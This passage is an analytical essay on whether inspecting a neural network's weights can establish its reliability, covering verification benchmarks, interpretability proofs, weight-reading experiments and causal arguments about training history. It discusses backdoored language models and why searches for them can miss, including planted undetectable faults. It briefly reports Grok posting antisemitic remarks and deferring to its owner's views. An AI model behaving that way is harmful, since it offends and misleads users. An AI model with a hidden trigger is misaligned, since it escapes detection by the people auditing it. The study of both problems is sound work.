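The theorem describes how the difficulty of verification grows across the whole family of ReLU networks as they get larger. If the usual belief is right, it implies that no verifier can be both fast and conclusive on all of them, but not that any particular trained network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. The verifier still proved several properties, including that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. It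 never had to try out states for anything like 300 units in succession. Its running time depended heavily on the property being checked. For one test point, proving that small input changes would not alter the advice took 6 seconds, but allowing changes ten times as large increased the time to about four hours.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven took part in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Three tools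 settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first studied those problems, some took days and some did not finish. Anthropic's Claude, directed by two researchers for two months, did most of the work on the second-placed verifier, so the tools may now improve faster.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for it. A language model with 8 billion weights is nearly 60 times larger. The type of network also affects how hard it is to verify. The image classifiers in the set that most resemble language models, called vision transformers, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights and two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

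Most of the properties are also local. A typical one states that changing the pixels of one image by less than a certain amount will not change its label. The 18 proofs for VGG16 therefore cover small regions around particular images, and do not establish how often the network labels new images correctly. Some proofs, in a set of control problems, cover every state a system can be in, but those networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights.

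The competition has one set of problems about language, which uses two classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical queries. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding counterexamples to 662. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs begin from those numbers, so they do not cover whether that model represents the sentence properly. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a general-purpose language model, though the developers of one competing verifier have begun work on a method for large GPT models.

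A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. The organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the networks run on chips that round. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a case very close to the boundary of a property may be classified differently depending on the numerical details of the calculation. A proof about weights therefore has to come with a specified hardware and software stack, as does the determination claim.

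Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove a language model reliable, because a verifier also needs the standard c written as a formula. "The score for this label is the highest" is easy to write as one, but nobody has a formula that is satisfied by all and only the correct answers to medical questions. Without one, a verifier could at best prove something related to reliability, such as that the model never outputs a particular string.

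### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues wanted proofs about a network's overall accuracy, not only about small regions. In the notation used earlier, they looked for a number b such that

R(θ, s, D, c) ≥ b

where D gives every set of four numbers the same chance and c requires the output to be the largest. Running all 16.8 million inputs gives the best possible b, at great expense. They asked whether knowing how the network works would make the proof cheaper.

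The networks use a simple method. An attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token contributes to the result, gives more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by three gets about 40 times as much. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

This structure lets a proof skip most of the inputs. Take the sequence 50, 12, 30, 7. Suppose the network outputs 50 for every sequence that contains 50, ends in 7 and uses no numbers other than 50, 7 and 12. Suppose it also outputs 50 for every such sequence with 30 in place of 12. Because attention blends the contributions in proportions that add up to one, Gross and colleagues can prove that the network must also output 50 for the original sequence, without running it. The number of cases to check then grows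 with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. "Sub-cubic" proofs reduce the work further by grouping many cases together and assuming the worst about each group. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
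| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a refinement for adding up parts | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guarantee falls by less than five points. The next step reduces the operations by a further factor of only 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the proof can show that the answer is right for a smaller share of inputs, and it has to count the others as wrong.

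One source of this loss is bounding each part of the network separately and then adding the bounds. Suppose one part contributes 0 in case A and 10 in case B, while another contributes 10 and 0. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes each part's minimum separately can guarantee only a total of at least 0 + 0 = 0, because it discards the fact that the two minimums never occur together. The refinement missing from the last row of the table recovers some of this information.

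The guarantee also depends on how accurately we understand the network. Some proofs assume that the attention pattern varies only with the size of the number attended to, and ignore small deviations. Among proofs of the same type and length, Gross and colleagues found better guarantees for networks that fitted this description more closely, though the correlation was moderate even for the type of proof where it was clearest. They suggest using the guarantee to score the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops this idea with a checking program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. The paper cites two later applications of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

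For the small networks, the accessibility claim is true. Someone who knows D and c can study the weights and establish that a network is right at least 95% of the time without running it on most of its inputs. It is much less clear that this would work for a language model. The small networks have one layer and lack some standard components of larger ones, and their task has an exact right answer. Gross and colleagues also found a problem that would probably get worse with size. When they simplified several grids of weights separately, each simplification introduced a small error. In the real network these errors mostly did not accumulate, but no one could give a short reason why, so the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. This reduced the guarantee to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such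 errors stay small. They suggest that future work might instead estimate what typically happens. Such an estimate would be a probability for a limited reasoner rather than a proof, and a later section discusses probabilities of this kind.

### Do worst cases matter for ordinary networks?

One might object that this hardness doesn't matter in practice. Katz and colleagues' theorem depends on networks built to encode logic puzzles, and nobody trains a network for that purpose. The results of the 2026 competition even support the objection, since four tools solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

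The objection is right that NP-completeness alone doesn't show that a given trained network is hard to verify, but it doesn't show that the network is easy to verify either, and the measurements are mixed. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The leading verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems and failed to settle 2,994 of them, about 5%. For one of the six networks, it failed to settle 14.33%. Nobody designed these networks to be hard to verify, and their training should have made them easier to verify than most. They are also tiny compared with language models.

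Two sets of weights can produce the same outputs but differ in how hard it is to prove things about them. Another set of problems in the competition comes from a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it calculates the same function but is harder to verify. Verifiers save time on units that stay on, or stay off, throughout the range of inputs being checked. Relusplitter replaces some of these with units that switch within that range. The two leading tools still solved all 120 problems in the set, which included some of the original networks, while the fourth-placed tool solved 108.

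The objection also assumes that the network being inspected is ordinary. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, a model's producer can in some settings plant a fault that no efficient inspection will find. So an inspector who dismisses worst cases relies on a belief about who made the weights and how, as well as on the weights themselves.

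## What reading the weights has revealed so far

A proof must hold for every input in the range it covers, so proofs about large networks are very hard to obtain. Studying the weights can also yield weaker results, such as an estimate of the network's accuracy, a description of what it does, or the source of a fault. Researchers have obtained all of these from real networks, though mostly small ones, and often by using more than the weights.

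### Estimating accuracy from the weights

In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and four colleagues at Google published *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They trained 120,000 small image classifiers on four sets of pictures, varying the training settings so that some classifiers were accurate and others were not. They summarised each classifier's weights with simple statistics, such as the mean and variance in each layer, and trained a second program to predict accuracy from those statistics. Its predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among classifiers left out of its training. It could also rank classifiers by accuracy when they had been trained on a set of pictures that none of the classifiers in its own training had used.

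The program estimates how reliable a network is without running it, as should be possible by inspection if the accessibility claim is true. But it could learn to do this only because Unterthiner and his colleagues had already run thousands of similar classifiers on test images and scored their answers. Those scores in effect supplied the population D and the standard c. Someone who has one set of weights and no scored classifiers like it cannot use the method.

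The figure of 98% also sounds more precise than it is. Suppose the classifiers' accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 2% of the variance remains unexplained, the typical error of a prediction is

15 × √0.02 ≈ 2.1 points

That is good enough to separate well-trained classifiers from badly trained ones. An operator could not use it to tell whether a model is right 97% or 99% of the time, although a model that is right 99% of the time makes only a third as many mistakes as one that is right 97% of the time.

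Later researchers have turned this kind of work into a field called weight-space learning, which treats trained networks as data for other networks. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, divide it into understanding weights, representing them and generating new ones. One difficulty is that different files of weights can describe the same network. If two units in a layer swap places and take their connections with them, every output stays the same (apart from rounding). A layer of 10 units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings. The mean and variance of the layer's weights are the same for all of them, which may be one reason Unterthiner's crude statistics worked so well. But a program that reads the weights one by one has to handle every ordering. *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists these symmetries among the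 field's main challenges, along with the move from small models to larger ones.

Atkinson observed in 2024 that much of the work on reading weights had focused on recovering a network's training settings or its test performance. Researchers can record both for every network in a collection, so they can give a learning program as many correct answers as it needs. They cannot provide such answers for faults that nobody has discovered yet.

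A model may be easier to inspect when it is a modified version of one that people already know, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only the change. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that these differences are not generally interpretable either, and they train models to describe them in ordinary language. For this training, they use changes whose content they already know. Their method may also benefit because training on one narrow subject can leave clearer traces in a model than the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

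### Recognising what a network is for

A general-purpose language model can sometimes read weights without being trained to. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify them, repair them or write new ones. Willison (2026) notes that they call the work a blog post, though it is written like a paper. They also released logs of the experiments, with the prompts, Astra's replies, the code it ran, the test results and the edited networks, according to a Czech report, Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* (2026).

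Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that Astra had Python tools and could check the target network's behaviour in only some experiments. The experiment that relied most purely on reading the weights used four networks that played the video games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. According to РБК-Україна's *GPT-6 Astra виправила іншу нейромережу*, a Ukrainian news report, Astra had to work out which game each network was for from the numbers alone, without running the games or watching any play. It identified all four correctly.

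Most people can't interpret a model's weights. The Hindustan Times gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and says even a specialist would struggle to tell what sort of model such numbers came from. Four correct answers out of four are therefore impressive, but four is a small sample, and a network's shape can reveal part of the answer. For instance, a network with three outputs fits a game with three possible moves better than a game with nine.

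Recognising a network's task is also different from judging how well the network performs it. An inspector could correctly identify two networks as Pong players without being able to tell that one wins nine games in ten and the other wins five. The accessibility claim is about reliability, so the experiment supports it only indirectly, by showing that a reader can extract some meaning from raw weights.

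Willison found that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run on his laptop, could also interpret the weights in one of the post's examples. Claude Opus 5.5's mixed results with small image networks, mentioned earlier, are less encouraging. But a model that reads weights correctly only some of the time can still be useful if there is another way to check its answers, and anyone can check them for a small network by running it.

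### Repairing a language model

Takehi and colleagues' best-known experiment concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba language model with about 800 million weights. On mathematical problems, the model tended to repeat the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's Chinese report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* says that 85 of an initial 96 answers ended this way.

Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in a Python environment and run the model on practice problems from the training portions of two sets of mathematics questions, GSM8K and MATH, for up to 50 rounds. It traced the repetition to a pattern that the model's 15th and 19th layers were adding to its internal numbers. Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern within such a list. In a simplified example, if a layer adds (6, 4) and the unwanted direction is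 (1, 0), halving the layer's contribution in that direction leaves (3, 4). Astra weakened the repetition signal by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Инк.

Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Astra did none of this, but Thomas points out in *Une IA modifie directement Qwen* that examples and the results of its own trials guided its changes. The table shows the results IT之家 reports for the version with 50 rounds of trials.

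| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct answers | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from answers that now finish. If 93% of answers run out of space, a model can score little more than 7%, however good its mathematics. Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way, and its score on MATH-500 rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. That is about four or five more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. The Russian report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local problem that a small edit could remove.

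This is good evidence that inspection can locate the cause of a fault in a language model's weights, partly because a mistaken theory about which layers caused the repetition would probably not have led to an edit that changed so few weights and cut the repetition by almost two thirds. But Astra did not discover from the weights that Qwen was unreliable, which was obvious from its answers. Without the trial runs, Astra would also have had much less to go on in choosing an edit. Because the experiment combined inspection with testing, its results do not show how far inspection would have got alone.

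After the edit, 51.9% of the answers on MATH-500 were still incorrect, but only 33.1% reached the length limit, so at least 18.8% of the answers ended normally and were wrong. Someone who had studied only the two layers would have had no reason to expect that number, because it depends on everything else Qwen does when solving a problem.

### Writing a network by hand

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write weights from scratch. Given descriptions and software tools, it produced three networks that played games without any training, РБК-Україна reports. One of them could play Go, according to the Hindustan Times. Writing a working network is in some ways a stricter test of understanding than recognising one, because a reader can guess the right game from a superficial clue, but guesswork will hardly ever produce a network that can play it.

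Engineers can go further when they write weights according to exact rules. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* describes a project by Divyansh Agrawal, who placed 11 extra layers in front of a Qwen model's own. The layers imitate a computer processor, and a compiler calculated all their weights without training. Agrawal says his processor passes the official tests for its type and has carried out 18 million instructions without an error. According to Willison, the programmer Drew Breunig then used Claude Opus 5.5 to build the processor of an old Nintendo games console into another Qwen model, and Opus found and used a set of tests published for that processor 15 years earlier.

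Someone gave each part of these handwritten networks its job, and a specification states the correct output for each input. Neither is true of Qwen's own layers, which were learned in training, so the legibility of the handwritten networks doesn't show that trained ones are legible too. A trained network may play Go by a method nobody has thought of, in which case there is no existing description of the method for a reader to recognise.

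Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who did not take part in the work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra can probably do these things only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same. If he is right, Astra may do best with the kinds of mechanism and fault that interpretability researchers have already written about, so it would be hard to know what to conclude when it reports no other kinds. The target networks are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, and Barez thinks a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models is still a long way off.

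### Neurons with one main job

Other researchers have tried to understand large models part by part, starting with neurons, the simple summing units described in the first section. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's history of this work. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, but found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things. Many concluded that networks store concepts in combinations of neurons, an arrangement they called superposition. From 2023 they used sparse autoencoders to separate these combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a short list of active "features" from a much longer catalogue.

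The first results were exciting, including a feature in a very small language model that seemed to represent God. But by 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different catalogues of features for the same model, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. The supposed God feature might also respond to text that was merely awe-inspiring or had no obvious connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the catalogues, for example to detect when a model was lying, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

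In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that the original hope had been roughly right. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the central passages on his blog, thezvi. Cammarata helped propose superposition, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. One neuron in a well-known image network appeared to respond to both cats and cars. When he looked again at the pictures that activated it, he decided that it detected a V shape. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. He thinks a neuron's several meanings are branches of one idea, rather than unrelated ideas that share a space.

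Cammarata supports this with an estimate based on "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. A neuron in such a model can give positive or negative outputs, and each sign is a pole that may have its own meaning. He estimates, from what he describes as preliminary audits, that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3.

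Some readers compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. Mowshowitz rightly objects that the two are not directly comparable. That year, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata had the language model GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. GPT-4 then used each description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of some sample texts. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7, where the predictions account for about half of the variation in the neuron's response.

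The two figures come from different models, different tools for producing the explanations and, most importantly, different standards. Under Cammarata's standard, the "iy" neuron counts as understood because it has one main job with a related offshoot. Under the 2023 standard, the description "detects the letters iy" would lose marks whenever the neuron responded to "do it yourself", so the same description could fail. The difference between 1.7% and 90% therefore does not measure how much easier modern neurons are to understand than those of GPT-2 XL, though they may well be easier.

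In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, the remaining 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The repair of Qwen shows that a small set of weights can matter a great deal, so an inspector would want to know whether the unexplained poles are scattered at random or concentrated in an important mechanism.

### From the parts to the whole

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has raised a more basic objection to Cammarata's optimism. He argues that knowing what each part does does not necessarily give a complete picture. Suppose one neuron responds to the names of medicines, another to questions about doses, and a third to text about children. An inspector could describe all three correctly and still not know whether the model gives a child's dose or an adult's when all three are active. That depends on the weights that connect them to later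 layers and on what else is active at the time.

Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, where each word filled in restricts the words that cross it. He thinks explaining an entire network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most. He considers "deception" a useful label to start from, but thinks the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking. The strongest version of his case is that a network's own mechanisms may be most of what interpretability needs, but he calls this highly speculative.

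A catalogue of jobs would support this answer if people could use it to predict what a model will do on new inputs. The crossword comparison suggests that they should be able to, since an explanation that really restricts its neighbours also has consequences for the output. But the 90% figure counts descriptions of single poles, and it could be correct even if nobody could use those descriptions to predict any of the model's answers.

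Goodfire's *vpd explainer* describes a method that splits the grids of weights themselves into simpler pieces, whereas a sparse autoencoder works on the numbers that pass between them. Goodfire applied the method to a network with 24 such grids and found only about 10,000 pieces. From these it could recover two of the network's procedures for attention, one that looked back to the previous token and one that directed information at the boundaries between grammatical units. These results describe how parts work together, which partly meets Nanda's objection, but they cover two simple procedures and not a model's answers to medical questions.

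### A control with untrained networks

Someone who finds a description that fits a neuron or feature might have found one just as easily if the network had learned nothing. Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson, Lucy Farnik and Laurence Aitchison tested this for sparse autoencoders in 2025. They applied the autoencoders in the usual way to untrained transformers with random weights. A language model then wrote descriptions of the features, and an automatic procedure scored how well each description predicted when its feature was active. The features of the random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones.

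A random network has learned nothing, so its features cannot be concepts learned in training. They probably reflect the text the researchers fed in. Even in a random network, the same word produces similar internal numbers each time it appears, and an autoencoder can pick out those numbers as a feature for that word. The description of the feature may be accurate, but it is not evidence about what training put into the weights.

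The result shows that a good interpretability score is weak evidence about a model's learned mechanisms unless untrained networks score much worse on the same test. It does not show that the features of trained networks are illusory. Nor does it refute Cammarata's estimate of 90%, because the control concerned sparse autoencoders, which he does not rely on. But his estimate would be more convincing if auditors had produced figures for both the trained network and a random one without knowing which was which.

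Some of Cammarata's examples stand up to this worry better than others. He found the V shape by asking what a set of pictures had in common, and a patient observer can find something in common between almost any pictures. He also recommends describing a puzzling neuron without groups of nouns, which gives the observer another way to arrive at a single label. A neuron in another model provides better evidence. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and he at first thought the mixture was arbitrary. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. A more flexible description could not have produced that result, because the addresses could have contained anything.

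### Finding a fault and finding none

There is much better evidence so far that reading the weights can find faults than that it can establish that none exist. An inspector needs to find only one fault to show that a model has a fault, and can then demonstrate it by running the model on a suitable input. But reliability is a claim about a whole population of inputs, so finding nothing wrong is informative only if the search would probably have found a fault if there was one.

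The trading firm Jane Street trained backdoors into three language models, which behaved normally until a particular kind of prompt changed their behaviour dramatically. It then ran a competition to find the triggers. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 describes trying prompts and studying the models' internal activity, without success, before turning to other methods that use the weights. These revealed the triggers for some of the models, but not all. saladino93 knew that all three models had backdoors. An inspector who didn't know this might have used the same methods on one of the remaining models, found nothing, and reported that it had no backdoor.

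Probability theory makes it possible to say how much a clean report is worth. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a fault of a certain kind, and let d be the probability that the search finds such a fault if there is one. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. The table shows the probability that remains after a search that found nothing.

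| Chance that the search finds a fault if there is one (d) | Probability of a fault after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

When a weak search finds nothing, the probability that the model has a fault hardly changes, however long the inspector spent searching. If the inspector finds a fault and confirms it by running the model, that probability rises to 100%, whatever d was. A method that works only occasionally can therefore be valuable for finding problems but almost useless for certifying that a model has none.

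It is hard to measure d. One way is to plant faults on purpose and count how many of them inspectors find, as Jane Street's competition in effect did. But the result applies only to faults like the planted ones. A method that finds nine out of ten backdoors that researchers inserted by narrow training may have a quite different success rate with faults that arose by accident during months of ordinary training. A high d for one kind of fault is also weak evidence of a high d for other kinds. For example, a search for endless repetition, however reliable, would have found no fault in Gemma, which answers more than 90% of the problems in MATH-500 incorrectly.

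Even a confirmed fault does not establish how reliable a model is, because reliability also depends on which inputs the model receives. A backdoor triggered only by one long, meaningless phrase may lower a model's reliability on ordinary questions by less than one part in a billion. But if an attacker who knows the phrase chooses the inputs, most of them will contain it, and the same model will be almost completely unreliable.

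## Training history as a cause that works through the weights

An operator who cannot tell from a model's weights how far to trust it might still learn something from how the developer trained it, even if training affects the model's behaviour only through the weights. A common objection is that the training history no longer matters because the operator already has the weights. This mixes a claim about what causes the model's behaviour with a claim about what is evidence of its reliability.

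### The argument and its graph

The claim about causes is the conclusion of a short argument:

1. A model's weights, its input and its inference stack together fix the probability of every output.
2. Anything else can therefore affect the output only by changing the weights, the input or the stack.
3. Training history changes the weights but not the input or the stack.
4. So training history affects the output only through the weights.

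The first line is the determination claim, and the second follows from it. The third, a factual claim about how people build and use models, is the most open to doubt.

A causal graph represents such an argument by drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Let H stand for the training history, X for the input, S for the stack and Y for the output, with θ for the weights as before. The arrows are

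H → θ

θ → Y, X → Y, S → Y

There is no arrow from H to X, S or Y, so every path along the arrows from H to Y goes through θ. The random draw would also need an arrow to Y, but we can leave the draw out as long as Y stands for an output that has some probability.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains, C screens off A from E if

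P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

In words, once we know C, learning A does not change the probability of E. Reichenbach saw that this typically happens when A causes E only by causing C. For example, unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who have HIV, those who caught it through sex should therefore be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way.

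Causal modelling has a general rule of this kind, the Causal Markov Condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), it states that a variable's direct causes screen it off from every other variable except its own effects. In the graph, the direct causes of Y are θ, X and S, and H is not an effect of Y. So

P(Y | θ, X, S, H) = P(Y | θ, X, S)

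We can derive this result without relying on the general principle, to which philosophers have proposed counterexamples. The output is y = f(θ, x, s, r), so once θ, x and s are fixed, only the random draw r can vary. The probability of y is then the probability of drawing an r for which f returns y. If r does not depend on the training history, learning the history cannot change that probability. A server that reused a random seed from training would break this condition, but the seed would then belong in the specification of the stack.

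Suppose that training on data with little Welsh produces weights θ₁ nine times in ten and θ₂ otherwise, while training on plenty of Welsh produces θ₂ nine times in ten and θ₁ otherwise. With θ₁ the model answers 80% of Welsh questions correctly, and with θ₂ it answers 95%. Someone who knows only that Welsh was scarce should expect

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 81.5%

of the answers to be correct. If Welsh was plentiful, the figure is 93.5%. But someone who knows that the file contains θ₁, and how θ₁ performs, should expect 80% in both cases.

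This derivation never used the third line of the argument. It works even if history affects the input and the stack, provided that we know what the input and the stack are. The third line matters only for a stronger claim, that the weights screen off history all by themselves:

P(Y | θ, H) = P(Y | θ)

People who say that history acts only through the weights usually seem to have this stronger claim in mind, and it can fail.

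### Two identical files with different pasts

Suppose two files of weights are identical bit for bit, but one came from months of training and the other from someone typing in the numbers, much as engineers have written small networks without training them. If both run on the same stack with the same inputs and random draws, f receives the same arguments each time and must return the same outputs. The two models therefore cannot differ in behaviour, or in reliability when judged on the same population of inputs by the same standard.

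Identical weights can also have different histories in ordinary training. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, changes its weights only when it gets a training example wrong. If it already classifies a picture correctly, showing it that picture again at the end of training makes its history longer but leaves its weights unchanged.

The duplicate test shows that the past can affect a model's behaviour only through the traces it leaves in the weights, the input or the stack. If two models respond differently to the same input with the same draw on the same stack, their files must differ, and a bit-by-bit comparison will find the difference. If the files are identical, it would be a mistake to trust one more because its developer used better data.

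Training history is still a cause of what a model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a cause distal when it works by bringing about another, proximate cause. Training is distal in this sense because it affects behaviour by producing the weights. On Reichenbach's definition, an event is not a cause if an earlier or simultaneous event screens it off from the effect, but screening off by a later event does not disqualify it. The weights come after the training that produces them, so they do not stop training from being a cause.

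We know that training history is a cause of a model's outputs because a developer who changes the training data gets different weights, and different weights can give different outputs. The screening-off equation alone does not show this, because it also holds for a barometer and a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, and the pressure screens off one from the other, although barometers have no effect on the weather.

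Two identical files can also differ in ways that don't affect their behaviour. One may be a company's original and the other a stolen copy. If the trained model recites a poem from its training data, we can say it has memorised the poem. The model whose weights someone typed in would recite the poem just as well, but "memorised" seems the wrong word, because it implies something about how the model gained the ability.

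### Why "it was trained on that" can explain an answer

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. This distinction helps show what training can add to an explanation when the weights already account for the output. A triggering cause is an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is an event that makes the triggering cause produce that effect. Moving a mouse triggers the movement of a cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes of that movement.

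Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It turns on the heater because someone once connected the two, which is the structuring cause. Ludwig points out that a structuring cause works by bringing about a condition that the effect needs, in this case the wiring.

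In a language model, the user's question is a triggering cause of the answer and training is a structuring cause, because training set the weights that lead from this question to this answer. Suppose a user asks for the price of a stamp and the model gives last year's price. A record of every multiplication would show how the question led to that number, but not why the number is last year's price rather than some other wrong one. The explanation is that the developer collected the training text before the price went up. It is a good explanation if later text would have produced different weights that led to the new price.

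Training is not the only structuring cause. In August 2025, Claude put stray Thai characters into English answers. It could hardly have done so without any Thai in its vocabulary, but its training on Thai text would have been a poor explanation of the fault, because the fault appeared after a change in the server configuration, with no change in the training.

Dretske wanted the distinction to show how beliefs and desires explain what people do. Ludwig rejects that theory, and one of his objections resembles the duplicate test. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their behaviour by their reasons, although they would have no past in which to learn anything. Similarly, the model whose weights someone typed in also gives last year's stamp price, although it was never trained on old text. An explanation that covers both models must therefore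 refer to their weights. The training explains how one of them came to have those weights.

Ludwig also argues that what a belief leads someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. A timid person who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, while an impetuous one may hit you. Likewise, a piece of training text affects an answer only in combination with the rest of the weights and the prompt. Saying that a model was trained on X can therefore explain a general tendency, but is rarely enough to explain the exact wording of an answer. Ludwig's objections count against explaining reasons by their history, but not against the distinction between triggering and structuring causes.

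### When history shapes the input

People often choose a model because of how its developer trained it. Suppose two identical files reach the public with different, but true, accounts of their origins, one as a model trained for medicine and the other as a model trained for law. Both answer 96% of medical questions and 84% of legal questions correctly. If 90% of the questions put to the first are medical and the rest are legal, its reliability is

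0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.84 = 94.8%

If the proportions are reversed for the second, its reliability is 85.2%. The weights are the same, and the difference of almost ten points comes from their history.

The graph now needs an arrow from H to X, so the third line of the argument is false and the weights alone do not screen off history. The weights, input and stack together still do. The two models have the same chance of answering any given question correctly. History has changed the population D but not the reliability profile.

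History and input can also be correlated when neither causes the other. For example, a Welsh council might commission a model trained on Welsh documents because its residents write to the council in Welsh, and those residents later send the model questions in Welsh. The graph needs another variable for the residents' language, with arrows to both H and X. Without that variable, the training data could appear to have influenced the questions. Once we know the question, the connection through language makes no difference to the probability of the answer.

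Published text about a model can also become part of its input. In a July 2025 statement quoted by Willison, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described two faults in its Grok 4 model. When users asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on that topic. xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it puts before the user's words, to tell the model not to trust outside sources about itself.

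The meme came from an earlier episode in which Grok had posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed that episode on an outdated instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If xAI was right, the effects of a fault in an earlier system prompt reached a later model's input through the meme. The meme reflected how people had used Grok rather than how xAI had trained it, but an article about a model's training data could reach the model in the same way.

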